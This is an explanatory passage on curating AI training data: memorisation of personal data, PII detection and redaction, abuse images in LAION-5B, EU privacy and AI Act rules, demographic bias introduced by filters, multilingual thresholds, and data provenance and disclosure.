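The opt-out rule leaves enough text for a run of 15 trillion tokens, so a developer loses much less than under a stricter rule. Xu, Turki and colleagues say that fully open models still trail the best open-weight ones, but that gap doesn't measure the effect of respecting opt-outs, because the models also differ in compute, languages and post-training. The rule leaves so much text largely because it counts silence as permission, and most of the text a developer can keep comes from people who never said yes or no.

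## People who appear in the data

An author who agrees to training can't agree on behalf of the people in the text. A blogger may be happy for a post about a neighbour's divorce to enter a corpus, even if the neighbour never wanted it online. A photographer may own the copyright in a picture of a child, but the child has more to lose from its use. US court decisions have no copyright, but they name people and describe their debts, illnesses and crimes. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large collection of reusable text, notes that S2ORC and peS2o, two widely used collections of research papers, contain many email addresses.

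Some people described in training data want to stay in it, such as a scientist who wants her name to stay attached to her discovery. Others want to be removed, but the public interest can outweigh their wishes. For example, voters' interest in knowing about a scandal counts for more than a minister's wish to hide it.

### Personal data and memorisation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as information about a person who can be identified. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) describe names, pictures and contact details as data that identifies someone directly. Other data identifies people indirectly if someone could reasonably link it to them. "The only vet in" a named village is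 therefore personal data, even without the vet's name.

A model has memorised a passage if it reproduces the passage word for word when given the words that came before it in training. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model that completes "My phone number is" with the number from its training data. Some completions are lucky guesses, so they tested a model that had trained on different text. That model completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them.

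A fact that is public in one place can still do harm in another. For example, a parish newsletter might print a woman's phone number so that people can sign up for a bake sale, and a model might later give that number to her violent former partner. Lee and colleagues warn that public personal data can violate people's expectations when it appears in a surprising context. A search engine would link to the newsletter page, which the parish could take down, but a model trained on the page can give the number without the source and may keep doing so after the page is removed.

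### What makes a model repeat a passage

Training on other text partly undoes what a model has learned from a passage, so the model retains more of a passage that appears often in the data. A larger model can store more of these details, and a longer prompt leaves fewer plausible continuations.

Carlini and colleagues found that models were more likely to memorise passages with more copies in the training data, and that a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. A model with 6 billion parameters reproduced 33% of the passages when given the preceding 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. These shares overstate memorisation in general, because the researchers chose a sample with many repeated passages.

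In an early controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the C4 corpus with and without its duplicates. They generated 100,000 texts with each model and measured the share of tokens that were part of a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The share was 1.9% for the model trained on the original corpus and 0.19% or 0.14% after deduplication, depending on the method. OpenAI later deduplicated the training images of its image generator DALL·E 2, also to reduce copying.

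*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) studied personal details more directly by adding made-up biographies, among other texts, to the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each text appeared a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256. When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion tokens, the larger model recalled personal details with close to 100% accuracy if the prompt supplied most of the rest of the biography. It did much worse if the prompt gave only the name.

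The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. If only the proportion mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion. But commercial models are much larger than 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorise from fewer copies, so they could memorise text that appears fewer than 2,400 times.

Timing also affected memorisation. Models given the added texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while models given them only in the last quarter memorised more than usual. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training. Because midtraining comes late, developers should also clean its data with particular care.

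Deduplication gives less protection to people whom many pages describe in different words. The researchers trained another model on differently worded versions of each biography, which a search for copies would probably miss. When there were many versions, the 8-billion-parameter model was better at recalling details from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies.

Models copy much less in ordinary use than these tests might suggest. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the output of three open models against their full training data. With ordinary sentences as prompts, at most 3 in 10,000 outputs were long passages copied in full, compared with 14 to 52 when the prompts came from training documents. With no prompt, the models often copied as much as they did with training documents, but most of the copied text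 was software licences, code and templates.

The study counted copied text of every kind, so it doesn't give a rate for personal data. *Hubble* suggests the risk is greatest when the person asking already knows a lot about someone, as a former partner would. But those details also make the answer easier to guess. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), a model with 560 million parameters produced only a few correct email addresses and phone numbers in each language, mostly when the prompt already contained strong hints.

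Developers can also change the training method. *Apertus* used Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so the model never learns to predict a whole passage. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, this kept word-for-word recall low, though recall rose slightly in the largest model for the most repeated texts. Goldfish loss may do less to stop a model from learning a fact that many pages state in different ways.

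### Finding and removing personal details

Searching by format is the way to find personal data that takes the least computation. A pattern for email addresses matches a run of permitted characters, an "@" and a domain name. Patterns also match text that isn't personal data, so developers add rules to exclude it. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of ten corpora, used one to keep ISBNs out of its count of phone numbers.

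Names are the most common kind of personal data, and they have no fixed format. Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026), in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, cite an analysis in which names made up 97.3% of the personal data detected in C4. In *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), pattern matching caught 800 of 900 personal details in 100 documents but missed all 100 referees' names. Three designs that included a trained model caught all 900. One of them, built on Microsoft's tool Presidio, took nearly 200 times as long per document, which is a serious drawback for a corpus of billions of documents.

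A trained detector uses the surrounding words to identify private data. OpenAI's Privacy Filter labels each token as harmless or as one of eight kinds of private data, such as a person's name or a password, and can replace what it finds with placeholders. For example, "Call Anna Weiss on 555-0142" becomes "Call PERSON on PHONE", and a model can still learn from the rest of the sentence.

de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report high precision and recall on a synthetic benchmark. But recall fell to 58% when they gave the filter bare details, such as a number with nothing to show that it was a phone number. In another synthetic test, recall ranged from 80% for Hausa to 93% for Portuguese. The researchers warn that the filter is more likely to miss names that are rare in its training data.

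*Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared a commercial detection service with rewriting by a large language model, using more than 20,000 sentences containing 108 kinds of personal data. The table shows its results alongside those for Privacy Filter.

| Method | Test text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | Synthetic benchmark | 94% | 98% |
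| Privacy Filter | Synthetic legal and medical questions | 41% | 80% |
| Privacy Filter, after further training on such questions | The same | 96% | 96% |
| Commercial detection service | 108 kinds of personal data | 52% | 53% |
| Rewriting by Gemini Pro 1.5 | The same | 80% | 99% |

Precision is low in the second row partly because that dataset counts only details about the person asking the question as personal. Rewriting works well but can take up to a third as much compute as training on the same data. A small model trained for the task did even better than Gemini Pro 1.5, so rewriting could take much less compute.

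Some private information, such as a sentence about someone's illness, has no set format or label. Minamoto and colleagues trained classifiers to find medical history, crime and disability in Japanese web text that named people. Their best classifier scored above 95% on data like its training set, in which a tenth of the texts were sensitive. On ordinary web pages, where such texts are much rarer, a smaller share of the texts it flagged were sensitive.

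Developers can also remove whole documents or sites. Ettinger and colleagues used a language model to check the first page of each PDF in Olmo 3's corpus. They deleted files that contained government ID numbers or login details, or that tied medical, location, job or similar details to a particular person. The EDPB recommends leaving out sites that by their nature hold sensitive data, such as social networks used mainly by children. Excluding a site takes little computing and doesn't depend on spotting each name, but the developer loses everything else on the site. Excluding a patients' forum, for example, protects its members but also removes their practical advice about living with the disease.

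### What removal takes with it

Detectors often remove text that isn't private. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined 4,648 tutoring messages that a company had already redacted. In 65% of them, the company's system had removed something that wasn't personal data. It had also missed 159 names. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), redaction caught every personal date in medical and legal texts, but only 13% of the dates it masked were personal.

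Jiang and colleagues measured how this affects a model. They invented 10,000 companies, treated the current chief executive's name as public and the incoming one's as private, and trained models to answer questions about the companies.

| Training data | Public facts answered correctly | Private facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted by the detection service | 0% | 0% |
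| Rewritten by a language model | 25% | 0% |

The detection service protected the private names by deleting all names. A model trained on a corpus filtered this way would be unable to identify who governs a country or who wrote a novel. Removing authors' names also removes the credit that many open licences require. Similarly, a filter that deletes patients' mobile numbers would also delete a hospital's emergency number from its contact page, because the numbers have the same format.

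A developer can limit the damage by considering what a detail reveals and about whom. Privacy Filter is meant to leave public information unredacted, though de Bourcy and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes redacts public figures and places when the context is unclear. OpenAI has tuned an internal version to distinguish private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence.

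### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Some images cause harm whether or not a model reproduces them. LAION-5B is a public index of billions of image links and captions, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Stanford University researchers reported finding 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Fortune (2023) reported that anti-abuse researchers had previously thought generators produced such images by combining adult pornography with innocent pictures of children.

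The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the abuse images. They relied mainly on hash matching:

1. Child-protection organisations keep databases of fingerprints, or hashes, of abuse images that people have already reported.
2. A program such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA computes a fingerprint for each image in the dataset. Similar images get similar fingerprints, so a resized copy should still match.
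3. The program compares the two sets of fingerprints and lists the matches.
4. The researchers report the matching links, and a child-protection organisation confirms them where it can.

Hash matching can find only images that are already in the databases. It also needs a copy of the image or a stored fingerprint, and many links in an old web dataset no longer work. The true number could therefore be higher.

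LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, took it offline just before the report came out. In 2024 it released a cleaned version with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). The new version does not change copies of the old index that developers had already downloaded, or models already trained on the images. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that open datasets are hard to clean when no central body hosts the images.

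The Observatory advises developers to check every new image collection against the lists of known abuse material, either with a tool such as PhotoDNA or through a child-safety organisation. Some developers also use classifiers to screen for sexual or violent images more broadly. Classifiers can catch images that nobody has reported, but they also miss some harmful images and flag some harmless ones.

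### What European regulators require

The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, and most AI companies rely on "legitimate interest". In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepted this as a possible basis for training (Fortune, *Europe's privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do*, 2024). Its draft guidelines of July 2026, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026, explain what the law requires of private organisations that collect training data from the web.

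According to the guidelines, consent is an unlikely legal basis for using personal data, because a developer can't ask everyone who appears on the web. They also state that a missing robots.txt file isn't consent. A developer may therefore be allowed under EU copyright law to copy a blog post that has no opt-out, but still have to justify using the personal data in it under the GDPR.

To rely on legitimate interest, a developer has to meet three conditions:

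- The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real, such as building a chatbot.
- The personal data is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work equally well.
- The rights and interests of the people concerned don't outweigh the developer's interest.

Much depends on what the people in the data could reasonably expect. They can expect scraping if they post on an open platform that warns about it, but not if the platform forbids and blocks it. In the EDPB's examples, a company would generally pass if it trains a text model only on material people have clearly made public, respects copyright opt-outs, limits memorisation and helps people exercise their rights. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator, without safeguards, would fail.

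Developers must also limit what they collect. Under the guidelines, they should set precise criteria beforehand, filter out recognisable formats such as phone numbers, and replace or anonymise personal data where feasible. They should also inform people individually if they can, for example by contacting each member of a closed group of 5,000 whose email addresses are known. A public notice is enough when the data comes from millions of strangers' old forum posts.

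Data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation has stronger protection, and the law in principle forbids its use. The EDPB accepts that developers will collect some by accident. It may tolerate this if the developer tried to keep such data out, deletes any it finds, makes it hard to extract from the model and monitors the model's output.

### Why deletion after training is hard

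The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. A search engine can comply by removing a link from its results. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) points out that a language model has no such link to remove, because training spreads information across the parameters without recording which page it came from. Retraining the model without the page would remove the data, but would take weeks of computing for a single request.

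An output filter is quicker, since it blocks a name or number before the user sees it. But *Apertus* notes that the information stays in the parameters. A filter therefore offers no protection for an open-weight model. The experiments on dangerous knowledge showed that unlearning is often easy to undo. The EDPB acknowledges that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model, and says unlearning could replace output filters or retraining if it ever guarantees deletion. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the legal blog Privacy World, welcomes this candour but argues that the EDPB's requirements don't always take the difficulty of deletion into account.

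Regulators have also disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. The Hamburg and Danish authorities have argued that parameters record statistical relationships between tokens, not information about people. On that view, an erasure request would apply to the corpus and perhaps the output, but not the model. The argument is more convincing for a name that appeared once in trillions of tokens than for a phone number that the model reliably repeats.

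## Whose language and images the filters remove

Filters that remove obscene pages, poor writing or explicit pictures also change how much of the data comes from or shows each group of people. Whether the remaining data represents a group well depends on what "represent" means. It can mean that the group's share of the text equals its share of the population, or that there is enough text for the model to work well for that group.

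These aims can call for opposite choices. Suppose 400,000 of the world's 8 billion people (0.005%) speak a certain language, which accounts for 2 billion tokens (0.02%) of a 10-trillion-token corpus. To match the language's share of the world's population, a developer would have to cut it to 500 million tokens. But if a model needs 20 billion tokens to write the language fluently, adequate coverage would require ten times as much text in that language as the corpus contains.

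Web text represents countries unevenly even before filtering. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) located the servers for a sample of pages in C4 and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites use servers abroad, so these figures probably exaggerate the imbalance.

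### What C4's word list removed

The list of obscene words used to filter C4 was originally meant to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the list to see what was missing. The filter had removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because long documents are more likely to contain at least one listed word.

The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered subjects such as medicine, law and politics.

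They also measured how strongly removal went along with 22 kinds of identity term, using pointwise mutual information:

log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

The result is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", had the highest values. In a sample of 50 removed documents, the researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list mostly removed what its users intended, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

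To study dialects, the researchers used a program trained on 60 million tweets and on census data for the places the tweets came from.

| Most likely dialect | Removed by the word list | Share of documents in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

The labels are rough because the program classifies texts rather than authors, and web pages differ from tweets. The table's figures imply that documents in African American English made up only about 0.11% of the total before the word list removed any. Dropping the list would have kept more of them, but the dialect would still have been very rare.

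Other corpora resemble C4 in this respect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 open corpora and found African American Language in as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the language, toxicity and quality filters they tested were more likely to keep text in White Mainstream English than text in African American Language.

### Whose writing gets a high quality score

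A quality classifier can favour some writers even without a word list. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter, which scores a page by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They used the schools' addresses to match each newspaper with local census data.

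For 968 of the schools, they estimated how the average score, from 0 to 100, varied with the school's surroundings. After allowing for the other factors, each of these differences went with a rise of about one point:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more local adults with a college degree
- a doubling of local home values
- four times as many students at the school

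Each effect is small, but they add up. One school might be in an entirely urban county, where 60% of adults nearby have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000. An equally large school might be in an entirely rural county, where the figures are 20% and $150,000. By these estimates, the urban school's newspaper would score about 11 points higher. Still, all the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, while using words like "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

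Gururangan and colleagues found little evidence that the score tracked other kinds of merit that could justify these preferences. Scores did not differ between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. In essays from an English exam, the question a student answered predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Among books that had won Pulitzer Prizes, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction. Classifiers with other reference sets, such as DCLM's, may produce different results.

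### How harm filters affect mentions of women and minorities

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven filters on the same web pages. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, found the people named in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that four of the filters removed. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives women's share of the mentions that remained.

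| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 21.2% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 21.4% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 22.1% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links as reference | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 24.7% |

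All five filters for harmful text removed mentions of women at the highest rate, and the group most affected was usually Western women. Stranisci and Hardmeier call this a systematic increase in women's underrepresentation, but the last column shows that the effect on the whole corpus was tiny. Most of the imbalance was already on the web, and the quality classifiers reduced it slightly. However, the quality classifiers could not replace a harm filter. The classifier based on Reddit links discarded 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those that the harm filters had flagged.

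The averages also hide differences between kinds of people. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but not among the most common in the unfiltered text. The method covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it misses most references to ordinary members of a group.

A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked for words that name groups in sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people. Both rates would be lower for all mentions on the web, because the study left out sentences that passed every filter. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones,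 so the results depend heavily on the choice of list.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure does not estimate the filters' usual precision.

### How OpenAI corrected a filter for DALL·E 2

OpenAI measured a side effect of filtering in a trained image generator and then corrected it. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. OpenAI set the classifiers' thresholds for high recall, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

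To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator called GLIDE, one on all the images and one on the filtered set. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. This happened because filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

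The company corrected the shift by reweighting the images that remained:

1. It drew equal numbers of images from the original and filtered datasets.
2. It trained a simple classifier to estimate which dataset an image came from.
3. It gave each image *x* in the filtered dataset the weight *w*(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*).
4. During training, it multiplied the loss on each image by that image's weight.

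OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Each dog then gets a weight of (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5, and each cat gets a weight of (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the balance.

The classifier has to be crude for this to work. A filter increases every surviving image's share of the dataset by the same factor, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give all the survivors the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI used a classifier simple enough to recognise only broad categories.

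With the new weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" each differed from the original data by only 1%. After further training with these weights, the filtered GLIDE model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one. But the unfiltered model had also favoured men for "a ceo", and the method was not meant to change that. It makes the training data match the original collection, which may not represent the world accurately or provide adequate coverage.

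For DALL·E 3, the next version of the generator, OpenAI made the filter itself less strict. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women, while other safeguards dealt with explicit requests.

Filters for image quality can have similar effects. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audits a common filter that uses a CLIP model to keep images that match their captions well. The filter was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and more likely to keep data relating to Western countries. Some of the groups it excluded more often were already scarce before filtering.

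OpenAI also deduplicated the same images to keep its models from copying them. When the company gave a model 50,000 prompts from its training data, the model reproduced the training image in a few hundred cases. Nearly all of these images were simple graphics, and all had close copies in the dataset, such as the same clock showing different times.

OpenAI searched for duplicate images by grouping similar images into 1,024 clusters and comparing images only within each cluster, because comparing every pair in the dataset would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. This found 85% of the duplicate pairs in a test, and repeating it with five different clusterings raised the figure to 97%. Removing duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter. The retrained model reproduced no training images when tested for copying, and human judges slightly preferred its pictures to the original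 model's.

### Why English thresholds fail in other languages

Rules that work for English can delete nearly everything in another language. Gopher's filter requires words to average at least three characters, but Chinese words are usually shorter. Chinese and Thai also don't separate words with spaces, so a program needs a special tool to count words.

Developers also have to identify each page's language, and the classifiers for this are surer of some languages than others. The team behind *FineWeb2* found that the best confidence threshold was above 0.8 for Arabic but about 0.3 for Swahili, where even that removed almost 65% of the pages. The team therefore sets each language's threshold at

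median score − standard deviation,

with a minimum of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.9. A language with a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a threshold of 0.85. One with a median of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets the minimum.

The team trained 207 models in nine languages to compare ways of setting cut-offs for the quality rules, and chose a different method for each group of rules. For FineWeb's rules, it chose cut-offs that would each remove 10% of the language's Wikipedia. For Gopher's quality rules, it chose cut-offs that would remove the same share of that Wikipedia as the English cut-offs remove in English. For the repetition rules, it placed each cut-off as many standard deviations from the average as in English. Models trained on the resulting data beat those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, although datasets that experts had built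 for one language were sometimes better.

Better filter thresholds can't make up for missing text. Of the 1,868 language-script combinations in the dataset, 70% get more than half their documents from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on such a corpus may learn a language's grammar but little about how people use it in conversation.

Many languages also lack enough good text to train a quality classifier, so researchers have tried using classifiers trained on other languages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on numerical representations of text, which are similar when texts have similar meanings, even in different languages. They used these classifiers to choose French training text for models with 1 billion parameters. Models scored 41.5% on average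 across tests when the classifier was trained only on Nordic languages, compared with 40.9% when it was trained on French and 39.5% without a classifier. Changing the classifier's random sample could shift French scores by 0.8 points, so the Nordic classifier's lead over the French one may be due to chance. The researchers also can't rule out that the Nordic classifier recognises formatting, such as Wikipedia's, rather than good writing.

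How much text to keep also depends on the language. With a classifier trained on many languages, keeping the top 15% of French pages instead of the top 10% raised the score from 40.6% to 42.1%. For Arabic, which has less text, keeping 56% worked better than keeping 10% and repeating it ten times.

In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) used translation to apply English quality standards to other languages. They translated about 5 million documents from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. Models with 1 billion parameters averaged 41.4% when trained on text selected by FineWeb-Edu's standard and 40.9% when trained on text selected by DCLM's. The averages were 41.2% for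 text selected by the best existing multilingual classifier and 38.5% for unselected text.

Translating standards from English might favour English-speaking cultures. To check, Sabolčec and colleagues tested models with 8 billion parameters on questions about the cultures of many countries. The models scored 61.6% with the translated FineWeb-Edu classifier, about the same as with the existing multilingual one (61.4%), and 59.3% with a version trained only on English text. Translation therefore seems to add no cultural bias. But both of the higher-scoring classifiers select for quality, so the comparison can't show whether doing so disadvantages some cultures.

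### What would show harm in a finished model

Developers can reply that any filter has to favour some text over the rest, and Gururangan and colleagues agree that some selection is inevitable. Developers can also argue that a more capable model helps all its users. For example, someone who asks a chemistry question in African American English benefits from the chemistry the model learned from standard English.

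Even if this reply is true, filtering may leave some users worse off relative to others. Suppose an unfiltered model answers 60% of questions correctly in standard English and 54% in a dialect, while a filtered model answers 66% and 57%. Both groups gain, but the gap grows from 6 points to 9. If the filtered model answered only 52% of the dialect questions correctly, it would be worse for dialect users in absolute terms. Dodge, Gururangan, Stranisci and their colleagues did not train models on filtered and unfiltered text, so their audits can't show which of these cases occurs.

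Finished models treat dialects differently. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models did worse for speakers of non-standard dialects on tasks from translation to answering questions, and attributes such gaps partly to how developers collect and filter data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. The contrast was greatest in models trained with human feedback, which makes post-training a possible cause. Filtering and the dialect's scarcity on the web are other possible causes.

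Only a comparison of models trained with and without a filter can separate these causes. OpenAI's two GLIDE models provide one such comparison, and *FairDeDup* (2024) provides another, for models that match images with text. Removing half the images as near copies hardly changed accuracy on a standard test (89.7%, compared with 89.9%), but in some cases it reinforced gender disparities. A version of deduplication designed for fairness reduced these disparities.

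Longpre and colleagues trained models on C4 with and without its word-list filter, but they tested the models for toxicity rather than for how well they handled dialects. Researchers could repeat the experiment with the same number of tokens in each corpus, train several models on each, and ask every model the same questions in standard English and in African American English. They could train a third group of models on a corpus that repeats the dialect text many times. If only the third group did better in the dialect, loosening the filter would not be enough, and developers would need to collect more of the dialect or give it more weight.

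## Knowing and disclosing where data came from

Dodge and colleagues could measure what C4's word list removed because Google had published its filtering rules and Common Crawl had kept the original pages. For most commercial models, outsiders can't do this kind of audit because the developer doesn't publish the data's provenance. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it, on what terms the developer obtained it, and what the developer did to it.

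Quality, safety and permission are all hard to check without a record of where the data came from. A test score means little unless the developer knows whether the test questions were in the training data. Anthropic first reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had trained on only the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles. It later corrected its *System Card* (2025) for the model to say that the training data had also included the public test questions. It also replaced a chart of scores on those questions with scores on a set the model had not trained on.

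Researchers were able to find safety problems, including abuse images in LAION-5B and invented web links in Dolci, because anyone could inspect the two datasets. Developers also need to record which website each page came from, or they can't apply that website's opt-out if it later refuses permission. Recording the source is easy when a crawler downloads the page, but reconstructing it is much harder after the developer has pooled 152 datasets, removed duplicates and had a model rewrite some of the text.

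### Datasheets and data statements

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that each dataset come with a datasheet, like those that list what an electronic component does and the conditions it can withstand. The dataset's creators fill in the datasheet by answering questions in seven groups. The table gives a typical question from each group, with an answer for an invented archive of gardening forum posts.

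| Group | Typical question | Answer for the forum archive |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who made the dataset, and why? | A university, to study how advice spreads |
| Composition | What does each item contain? | A post and a username, sometimes a home address |
| Collection | How did the creators get the data, and did people know? | A crawler copied the posts in 2019, and nobody told the members |
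| Cleaning | What did the creators remove or label? | They deleted posts of under 20 words |
| Uses | What should nobody use it for? | Identifying members |
| Distribution | On what terms can others have it? | Research only |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors and handles removals? | Nobody since 2021 |

A developer who reads these answers learns that addresses need to be filtered out of the archive, that it still contains posts their authors have since deleted, and that its terms don't cover use in a commercial model.

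Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language data in 2018. A data statement records why the dataset's creators chose its texts, which variety of the language the texts are in, who wrote or spoke them, who labelled them, and in what setting. It should name the variety rather than just "English", because a model trained on American news may work badly for someone who writes Nigerian English. If the data statement for a toxicity classifier's training set showed that few of the labellers spoke African American English, a developer would have reason to test the classifier on that dialect before using it to delete training data.

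Both forms work best for collections that someone assembled deliberately. Nobody knows the age or dialect of the people who wrote 15 trillion tokens of web pages, so a datasheet for such a corpus can only describe its sources and rules and estimate the rest. Dataset creators fill in the forms themselves, usually without anyone checking the answers.

### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act makes limited disclosure compulsory. Under Article 53(1)(d), companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary is meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have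 until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies must use a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". They must report the sources and approximate amount of each kind of data, including user data and synthetic data. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that they must also list the websites that supplied the most data. For a large company, that means the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content.

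The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Item | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each | None |
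| Named public dataset | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Crawler and period | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Main websites crawled | Categories, such as patent archives and legal resources | Categories, such as mathematics and document-sharing sites |
| Users' conversations | From ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | From users who allow it or send feedback |
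| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Types of model, but no names |
| Other sources | Work samples made with experienced professionals | Physical texts the company acquired |

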